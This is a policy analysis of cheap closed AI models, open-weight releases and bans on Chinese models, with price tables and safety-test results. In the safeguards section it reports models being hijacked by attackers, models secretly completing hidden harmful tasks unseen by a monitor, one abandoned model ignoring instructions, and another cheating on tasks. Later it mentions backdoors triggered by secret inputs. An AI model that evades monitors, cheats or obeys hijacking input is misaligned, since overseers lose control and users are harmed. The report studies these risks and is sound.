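A lab that invests in safety can keep customers who care about price by offering a cheap closed model like this. The lab still runs the model, so it keeps its filters, account monitoring and revenue. A lab can also release a model's weights, which suits customers who want to adapt the model or run it themselves. But the lab has no filters or monitoring on copies it doesn't host, and it usually earns nothing from them.

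### What the cheap closed models cost

The table shows list prices per million tokens in October 2026. The OpenAI prices come from the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, and those for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (in Turkish). The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical agent job with 10 million tokens of new input, 90 million of repeated input and 2 million of output.

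| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $290 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $2.90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $2.90 |
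| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $2.97 |

OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. The example job costs only a sixth as much on Sol, because Sol's discount for repeated input is larger. At the bottom of the table, the two American models cost about the same as DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek charges much less for repeated input. (The Claude figures leave out a 25 per cent surcharge for storing input for reuse.)

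The price of output on Luna, OpenAI's cheapest tier, fell by 92 per cent in less than three months. The GPT-5.6 version cost $1 for input and $6 for output when it launched in July 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI cut this to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of that month, and the GPT-6 version followed in September at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI also ran a limited-time promotion in August that cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, according to a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*.

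Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, points out two catches in Anthropic's new price. The first is that Haiku costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, which would raise the example job to $14.50. Luna's price also rises, but only above 272,000 tokens and only to $0.20 and $0.75. The second is that Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Anthropic says that about 90 per cent of requests to the old Haiku were short enough for the lower rate, and that the new model costs about 75 per cent less to run on average (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*).

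A low price won't keep customers if the model can't do their work. Anthropic reports that Haiku completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, compared with 16.4 per cent for Luna and 70.6 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. Webmasto, citing VentureBeat, says Haiku needed its highest effort setting to reach 39.2 per cent and completed only about 20 per cent at its default setting. Anthropic recommends Sonnet or Opus for complex coding.

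None of these scores compares Haiku with V4.1 Flash, the two models Lindy would choose between. Lindy's chief executive said he would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices, so Lindy is an obvious test of whether Haiku is good enough.

### Safeguards on the cheap tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic match a model's safeguards to what it can do. Cheap models are usually less capable, so they often get lighter safeguards and fewer tests.

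OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol, Terra and Luna as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so the cheapest of the three needs strong safeguards, as the flagship does. OpenAI adapted those safeguards to each model's abilities, so they may differ between tiers. OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August and gave both models the safeguards described in the July card.

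Anthropic (2026) summarises its tests and safeguards for each model in its Transparency Hub. It works on the assumption that a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon could get substantial help from either Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Both models have the same automated filters against this as the older Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some legitimate biology research. Anthropic estimates that the two cheaper models are well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new weapons.

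Cybersecurity filters vary more. Free Press Journal reports that Haiku 5.5's filters are looser than those on other recent Claude models and allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's, but still block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic also blocked fewer kinds of cyber task on Sonnet 5 than on Fable 5 because it judged the overall risk to be low.

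Anthropic also tested Haiku less thoroughly. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated tests, without the trials involving human experts and other participants that it can add for frontier models. Part of its reason for concluding that Haiku doesn't reach the threshold for helping to develop new weapons was that more capable Claude models don't reach it either. That inference works only if Haiku is weaker than those models at every relevant task. Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

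The model's own behaviour matters more to most business customers than filters for weapons-related content. The table gives Anthropic's results for its old and new small models and for Opus 5.5.

| Anthropic's test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hijacks the agent within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Refuses harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
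| Refuses harmful tasks on a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Completes a hidden harmful task when a monitor can't read its reasoning | not given | 6% | 49% |

Haiku 5.5 is easier to hijack than Opus 5.5, but most of its weakness is in operating a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time. They succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time when it used software tools, as an email assistant mostly does. Gray Swan's tracker lists a 64.7 per cent success rate for attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro in a similar test. A company that moves from Opus to Haiku therefore loses some protection, but probably much less than if it moved to Kimi.

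Haiku refuses harmful requests slightly more often than Opus 5.5. It also did much worse at secretly carrying out a harmful side task, partly because it often declined to try. A small model may be safer in this respect because it is less able to deceive its monitors.

The results for Haiku 4.5 show the risk of keeping an old, cheap model on sale. Anthropic sold it for almost a year, and attackers could hijack it in about five out of six cases. A customer who switched from it to GLM-5.2 in the summer may well have ended up with a safer assistant. If a lab updates its cheap tier once a year and its flagship every few months, its most price-sensitive customers will often have the weakest protection.

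OpenAI considered only the cheaper of two new models fit to sell. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, the company released the mid-priced Sol a day after it abandoned the more advanced GPT-6.1 Astra, which often ignored instructions in testing. OpenAI says that Sol respects explicit restrictions more reliably than GPT-6 Sol did, and that it saw no attempts by the new model to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

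Other labs' cheap models vary as widely in safety as their expensive ones. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's low-priced Gemini 3.8 Flash often cheated on its tasks, while OpenAI's low-priced Terra was the hardest model to break. Customers therefore can't assume that a cheap model from a large lab is well protected, though it can be.

### When the cheap model takes sales from the flagship

A lab can't offer a low price only to the customers who are about to leave. Others will take it too, including some who would have gone on paying for the expensive model. The number of departing customers that a lab must keep for each existing customer who moves to the cheap model is:

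(profit on the expensive model − profit on the cheap model) ÷ profit on the cheap model

On the example job, a customer who moves from Sonnet to Haiku reduces Anthropic's sales by $46.10, and a customer who stays because of Haiku adds $2.90. If Anthropic earns the same percentage profit on both models, it would need to keep about 16 customers who were going to DeepSeek to make up for each one who moved down from Sonnet. On the same assumption, OpenAI would need to keep about five for each customer who moved from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol.

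The true number could be much lower. Some customers who move down would have left anyway, and others will spend what they save on more tokens. Anthropic also promotes using Haiku for the simple parts of a coding job and Opus or Sonnet for the rest. That might make the expensive models more attractive, since the whole job costs less.

During OpenAI's summer discount on Luna and Terra, its other models lost some of their share of OpenRouter's tokens. If all of that lost share went to Luna and Terra, about a quarter of the two models' gain came from OpenAI's other models.

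A lab can't avoid the problem by refusing to offer a cheap model, because its customers can buy one elsewhere. Z.ai, for example, prices GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 and $0.50, according to Nolan. OpenAI says its strategy is to make each generation of models do more work at a lower cost.

Anthropic's filters still apply to a customer who moves from Sonnet to Haiku, so the move probably adds little harm through use. But the other route to harm is through lost income, and on the example job Anthropic's income from that customer falls by 94 per cent, nearly as much as if the customer had gone to DeepSeek.

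### Three American open-weight releases

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. Because people who download a model can retrain it, its refusals don't reliably show what a determined attacker could do with it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to be as dangerous as possible.

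Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers did this for biology and hacking. They trained the larger model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on puzzles from hacking competitions. In their August 2025 paper, they reported that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable than other open models of the time.

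This test was more demanding than checking refusals. But a standard based on what other open models can do gets easier to meet as those models improve. A release that would have given attackers something new in August 2025 might give them nothing new now that they can download Kimi K3. If every developer applied the same standard, each release could pass while attackers' abilities kept growing in small steps.

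Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, also under Apache 2.0. It has 30 billion parameters and scores 35 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). A Qwen model of similar size scores 38, and Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 scores 57. Verdict reports that Meta trained Glimmer partly on Muse Spark's outputs. Meta says it evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its policy on severe risks, and assessed whether the model was suitable for an open release.

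Glimmer would cost about three times as much as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for the example job, and it scores ten points lower. LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* lists it on OpenRouter at $0.30 for input, $0.04 for repeated input and $1.10 for output, which would bring the job to $8.80. Glimmer's advantage is that it runs on a powerful laptop, but then no host can see what the user asks.

Nvidia's Nemotron models are also free to download. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it gains when companies run more AI, whoever made the model. Nemotron's safety results are mixed, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's contest. A company that replaces DeepSeek with an American open model therefore doesn't necessarily get a safer one.

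### Who uses them, and what they used before

In the year to November 2025, OpenAI's open models, called gpt-oss, processed 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and DeepSeek's processed 14.37 trillion, according to a16z. OpenAI's models were available for less than four months of that time, so comparing the totals is unfair to them. They averaged about 14 billion tokens a day after their release, compared with about 37 billion for DeepSeek's over the full period. DeepSeek's daily use was probably above that average by the autumn, because OpenRouter was growing. Still, gpt-oss was a substantial success for a new release. Nvidia wasn't among the top ten developers of open models, so its models processed fewer tokens than those of Google, which ranked tenth with 0.82 trillion.

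Lisk found that open models compete much more with each other than with closed ones, which suggests that gpt-oss took most of its users from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama rather than from OpenAI's paid models. The timing is consistent with this, since gpt-oss was gaining users in late 2025 while open models as a group were losing share to closed ones on OpenRouter. DeepSeek became less dominant among open models over the same year, but Qwen, MiniMax and Moonshot were also growing, so much of the use that DeepSeek lost probably went to other Chinese developers.

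The gains didn't give American labs a lasting lead. Chinese labs had the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Nolan cites. She adds that recent American releases, including Meta's, have generally not attracted developers the way Kimi K3 has. a16z found that open models tend to lose users when labs stop updating them, so a lab that wants to keep users with open models has to release a competitive one every few months.

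That would be expensive and would bring the lab's free models closer to the ones it sells. Glimmer scores 22 points lower than Muse Spark, too far behind to compete with it. But Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta has also said it will release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. The article attributes Meta's return to open weights partly to rising AI bills and companies' wish to control their models. An open Muse Spark would be a much stronger rival than Glimmer to both Kimi K3 and Meta's own paid service.

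### Whether to answer with open weights

The best argument for open releases is that some customers, such as Thomson Reuters and Harvey, want a model they can retrain, so Haiku or Luna can't satisfy them. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that many companies are building models for particular industries this way. If the only strong open models are Chinese, these companies will build on them. A lab that released an equally capable open model with better resistance to hijacking would protect their products, because that resistance is part of the weights.

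Price is a weaker reason for frontier labs to release open weights than it was a year ago. Luna and Haiku now cost about as much as the cheap open models, at least for short prompts, so a lab can compete for customers like Lindy without releasing a model's weights.

The main argument against frontier labs releasing open weights is that a lab can't take the weights back or stop attackers from removing the model's refusals of harmful requests, and it earns little from the release to pay for its safety work.

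Supporters of open models can reply that attackers already have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so an American model that is no more dangerous would help attackers little and give honest customers a safer choice. This is a good argument for releasing a model like Glimmer, but such a model attracts few of Kimi K3's users. To win those users, a lab would have to release a model at least as capable as the best Chinese open model, and a more capable one would give attackers new abilities. There may be only a narrow range of capability in which a release draws many users without adding to misuse.

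An American release also can't remove the Chinese weights from the internet. It can change what honest companies build on, but an attacker will pick whichever unguarded model works best.

The US government wants more American open models anyway. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their weights. A year later, officials were discussing how to promote American open models while discouraging the use of Chinese ones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report.

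David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, supports open models for another reason. He wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. On this view, open models keep the market competitive, and it would matter less whether they won users from Moonshot or from Anthropic.

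These policies favour models for being American and open, but neither quality makes a model safe. A programme that subsidised American open models without testing them could end up paying companies to switch from GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, to Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The government could avoid this by making support depend on CAISI's test results.

### How to tell whether either strategy works

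Spending figures are a poor measure of whether cheap closed models keep users. If every Sonnet customer moved to Haiku, Anthropic would keep all of their work, but the spending figures would look as if it had lost nearly all of their business. Such switching could explain some of the fall in Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway by November. A better test would track which model each customer used for each kind of work before and after Haiku 5.5 came out. OpenRouter and Vercel have such records for their own customers.

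Even those records would show only who switched. To find out who stayed because of the low price, a researcher could use the jump in Haiku's price at a prompt length of 100,000 tokens. Customers with slightly shorter prompts got a 90 per cent price cut, while those with slightly longer ones got 50 per cent. The two groups are probably similar in other ways. If low prices keep customers on closed models, a smaller share of the first group than of the second should have moved work to DeepSeek since October.

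The researcher would have to sort customers by the length of the prompts they sent before the release, since some will have shortened their prompts afterward to get the lower price. The dividing line would be about 80,000 tokens by the old Haiku's count, because the new Haiku splits the same text into more tokens.

Releasing the open weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would be a useful test, if Meta goes ahead with it. If customers who adopt the model use Kimi K3 and Qwen less, that would suggest the release had drawn use away from Chinese developers. If they instead use Claude, GPT or Meta's paid service less, the release would have moved use away from services with filters and monitoring. Router data would not cover companies that run the model themselves, so someone would also have to ask companies such as Airbnb which model they build on and what they would have used otherwise.

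## Government and company bans on Chinese models

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the company didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app. He worried that their data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would influence the app's answers. Yet Microsoft was already selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, where it controlled the data.

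Many governments restrict DeepSeek's app or their own staff's use of DeepSeek, but leave private companies free to use the weights. The table sorts the main measures by what they block.

| What the measure blocks | Examples | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| An app on official devices | Virginia, Taiwan and Australia, early 2025 | Everything, for private use |
| Government purchases and contractors' work | US defence law, December 2025; order to US civilian agencies, July 2026 | Everything, outside government work |
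| An app in a country's stores | Italy, January 2025; South Korea, February to April 2025 | Weights and other hosts |
| The developer's own API | Italy, in principle | Weights and other hosts |
| Weights on private hosts | None in force in the US; officials considered making hosts liable | – |
| Any commercial use | A US Senate bill of January 2025 | – |

### Apps, devices and personal data

Italy acted first, on 30 January 2025, when its data protection authority, the Garante, used EU privacy law to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

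South Korea's privacy commission got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in the country on 15 February 2025, though people who already had the app could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in Beijing without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its practices.

Other governments restricted use only within their own organisations. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered agencies, under the government's protective security rules, to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services.

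In the United States, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia were among the first to restrict DeepSeek. Virginia's order bars state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on state devices and bars everyone from using it on the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that also covered other Chinese models.

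None of these measures stopped a company in Milan or Seoul from running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. A privacy regulator can act when a company collects people's data, but DeepSeek collects nothing from a copy that someone else runs. A government can inspect its own phones and networks much more easily than it can find a file on a private computer.

### What US agencies and contractors may use

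US federal purchasing rules go further because they cover models as well as apps. President Trump signed the annual defence law on 18 December 2025 (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026). Section 1532 gave the defence secretary 30 days to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). It also forbids contractors to use this AI in their work for the department.

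The section requires a ban only on AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and companies linked to them, though Legis1 summarises it more broadly as a ban on covered AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. For other Chinese developers, the secretary only had to consider a ban. The linked companies include any in which High-Flyer owns at least 20 per cent. Freshfields points out that contractors therefore have to investigate both who made a model and who owns the maker.

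Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies reviews risky suppliers and recommends action. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, and the defence department and the director of national intelligence can do the same for their own agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

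Orders from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and from the US defence and intelligence authorities now exclude DeepSeek. The DHS order, dated 24 July 2026, tells civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). An agency that had bought Lindy's assistant would therefore probably have to remove it, even though the DeepSeek model behind it runs in the United States. The defence and intelligence orders are narrower, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

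DHS gave agencies 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order on 20 October. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

Under the order, a contractor whose contract contains the relevant clause must make a reasonable effort to find out whether it or its subcontractors supplied or used anything built on DeepSeek. It must report anything it finds within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

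The DHS order names no other Chinese developer. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, and the order gives the agency responsible for the site no reason to remove the model.

A pending Senate bill, S. 765, would add little to these orders. It would require the White House budget office to write rules for removing DeepSeek's app and any High-Flyer successor to it, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

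### What officials have considered for private companies

Private American companies can still use Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest restriction in January 2025, a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Officials have since considered several narrower measures.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, and says this would effectively block American access to their technology. That probably overstates the effect, because the list requires a licence to export American products and technology to a listed company but doesn't forbid downloading that company's published weights.

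Being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List does not necessarily stop a developer from gaining customers. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, but the company's models gained customers on Vercel's gateway in 2026 and are available through Amazon's cloud, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. A listing may still make it harder for a developer to get American chips, or make cautious customers look elsewhere.

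Treasury sanctions would be much stronger, because they generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop Amazon from paying it a share of the revenue from Kimi K3. It is less clear that they would stop a company from using weights it had downloaded for free.

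Officials also discussed an executive order that would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if attackers compromised them. Of all the proposals, this one would have changed hosts' incentives the most, because a host that might have to pay for a hijacking has a reason to install filters. But it would have covered only Chinese models. The proposal and the Commerce Department's draft supply-chain rules both stalled because other officials worried about the effect on innovation.

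By July 2026, several opponents of stricter rules had left the administration. The remaining officials reportedly preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models gradually, through purchasing rules, warnings and the threat of a listing. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began an investigation in April 2026 and wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. A letter from Congress doesn't oblige a company to change its model, but it puts pressure on the company by taking up lawyers' time and bringing unwelcome publicity.

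In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support and that officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

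Airbnb said it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The company evidently thinks being associated with Chinese models could hurt its reputation, and the disclosure plan relies on that concern.

Disclosure could help customers who don't know what they are using, such as programmers who pick Cursor's Composer 2. But the label would give the model's country of origin, which is a poor guide to its safety. A customer would learn more from the name of the host and the results of a hijacking test.

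On 16 November the Commerce Department announced the latest American restriction, which would require American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The restriction could slow Chinese developers' next models or raise the prices of their own APIs. It doesn't raise costs for an American host that already has DeepSeek's weights and its own chips.

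### How a ban changes the choice

A restriction that stops short of a complete ban works like an extra cost. The earlier rule for when a buyer gains by leaving a closed model becomes:

saving > loss in quality + value placed on the loss in safety + cost of compliance

In the earlier example, a company saved $90,000 a month by moving its email assistant to a cheaper model. Lower quality cost it $30,000 and expected hijackings cost another $30,000, so its net gain was $30,000 a month. A measure changes the company's decision only if complying costs more than $30,000 a month.

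Suppose the cheap model is DeepSeek's and a tenth of the assistant's use comes from civilian agencies. The company could keep the closed model for the agencies and use DeepSeek's for everyone else. It would lose a tenth of its $30,000 gain, or $3,000, and might spend $8,000 a month maintaining two versions and checking its suppliers. The table compares this case with other invented ones.

| Measure | Monthly cost to the company | Gain left from switching |
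|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30,000 |
| State employees can't use DeepSeek's app | $0 | $30,000 |
| Company must disclose the model, and some customers leave | $12,000 in lost profit | $18,000 |
| Civilian agencies can't use DeepSeek | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Same rule, but the company picks Qwen at $15,000 a month | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Sanctions: 2 per cent monthly chance of a $2 million penalty | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

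Only the sanctions keep the company on the closed model. The rule for civilian agencies also changes its behaviour, but mostly benefits Alibaba. If Qwen is as good as DeepSeek and as hard to hijack, the company earns more by using Qwen for all customers than by running two versions. To make a company switch, a ban on one Chinese developer only has to outweigh the price difference between that developer and the next cheapest, which is usually small.

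The cost of compliance also falls more heavily on small users. Spending $8,000 a month on checks would deter a company that saves $5,000 by switching, but not one that saves $1 million. Such rules may therefore reduce the number of companies that use DeepSeek much more than the number of tokens it processes.

Price cuts by American labs make bans more effective. Claude Haiku 5.5 now costs about as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so where Haiku is good enough, even a small compliance cost for using DeepSeek would lead a company to choose Haiku, although it might do so without a ban. Companies that want to retrain a model resist bans much more.

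### Whether bans have reduced use

There is no sign that the DHS order reduced use of Chinese models across the market. They held the top three places on OpenRouter by tokens in October 2026. According to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, they held the top four, with DeepSeek first, in the 30 days to mid-November, most of which came after the order was published.

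OpenRouter's rankings are a weak test of the order's effect, because the order doesn't apply to most of OpenRouter's customers. They suggest only that it didn't deter many private companies. Public data doesn't show use by the agencies the order covers. Several agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, had already restricted DeepSeek, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), so there may have been little use left to stop.

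The best-studied block of an AI service is an earlier one, of the American service ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used hourly records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

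Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, based on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This suggests that many people kept using ChatGPT or soon returned to it, so the block reduced use for only part of the time it was in place.

The effect on output is less certain. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither study measured ChatGPT use directly.

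A ban on DeepSeek's app should be even easier to get around than Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Only OpenAI ran ChatGPT, so Italians had to disguise their location to reach it. Someone who loses DeepSeek's app can legally use the same weights through an American host. Most users won't look for one, so removing the app from stores could still reduce casual use of the chatbot, but it would have little effect on companies that use models through an API.

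The DHS order makes a better test possible. OpenRouter or Vercel could compare customers that have civilian contracts with similar customers that don't, before and after 20 October. If the contractors moved from DeepSeek to Claude, that would support the case for bans as a safety measure, but a move to Kimi probably wouldn't.

### Why governments ban them

DHS mostly objects to where data goes. Its order cites DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese government's power to demand data from companies, the personal information DeepSeek collects when users open accounts, and the risk that officials will type secrets into its apps. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that DHS describes these as risks and hasn't established that DeepSeek transferred any government data.

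These reasons apply to DeepSeek's own app and API but much less to a copy of its weights on an American server. The order also covers products built on such copies. DHS mainly argues for including them because the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Someone could train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, and testers might miss this. That is a reason for caution with any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones.

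CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of DHS's privacy concerns could also apply to American AI models. According to Crowell & Moring, the defence and intelligence orders give no reasons.

Virginia is a partial exception. Its governor cited not only data security and Chinese government access but also studies that found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The order still covers only DeepSeek, not other models that are easy to jailbreak.

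Espionage is a legitimate reason for a government to ban an app, and a rule for that purpose doesn't need to mention jailbreaks. Such a ban is a problem only when people treat it as protection against unsafe AI in general. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Grok 4.5 or Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would comply with the DHS order, although both models did badly in safety tests.

A wider ban on Chinese models would also exclude safer ones. A company forced to replace GLM-5.2 with a weak American model could get a model that is easier to hijack. The current DHS order avoids this mistake because it names only DeepSeek, which has the lowest safety grade of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. That seems to be luck, since DHS doesn't mention the grade or compare DeepSeek with other developers.

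The agencies' other main complaint is distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers of systematically copying American models. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Sanctions for copying would protect American labs' property and revenue. Any effect on safety would be indirect and depend on how the labs spent that revenue.

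American labs have a commercial interest in bans. OpenAI suggested in March 2025 that the United States and its allies should ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies bring officials a proposal to restrict open models every few months. However, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models.

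A government that wanted to use its purchasing power for safety could require models to pass a test instead of banning Chinese ones. For an agent that reads email, it could set a maximum hijacking rate, measured on the same host the agency would use. This rule would treat Grok and Kimi alike and give developers a reason to improve. It would not address espionage, so the government would still need separate rules about who can see its data.

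### When the United States cut off its own models

Some government measures have made Chinese models more attractive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The directive began the three-week suspension that cut off foreign customers.

For a company in India or Germany, the risk of another suspension adds to the cost of using Claude. If a three-week loss of access would cost the company $200,000 and it expects one every two years, the expected cost is about $8,300 a month. In the email example, that would raise the gain from switching to an open model from $30,000 to more than $38,000 and outweigh several years of small price cuts by Anthropic.

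To avoid this loss, a careful company could keep using Claude and test an open model as a backup. But once it has paid for that test, it can move more work to the backup whenever the price gap widens.

The suspension therefore works against the American campaign to have foreign companies rely on American AI instead of Chinese models, because it showed that officials can withdraw American AI at short notice.

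### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon make its developers' best model weights harder to get. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. The proposal includes the ban on exporting AI attack tools that had already led Tencent and Moonshot to reduce their models' hacking abilities.

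The draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines each one.

| Condition | Which Chinese models met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None; the largest used about a fifth as much |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
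| Among the world's top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on which rankings the ministries accept |

The third condition could apply to DeepSeek, whose models have fewer than 2 trillion parameters but rank first by use on OpenRouter. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because its low price made it popular. A model could also need one because it ranked among the ten safest.

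The commerce ministry's stated reasons are closer to AI safety than DHS's. Its spokesperson mentioned the risk that criminals or other groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk concludes that the controls on large models, chips and computing clusters are mainly about protecting intellectual property. Both motives would lead the ministries to restrict the most capable models.

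The draft is less strict than it first appears because it exempts weights that are already public and services that foreigners use through an API, app or website. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source releases. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation, told the *South China Morning Post* that the practical effect was unclear. He thinks the rules could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

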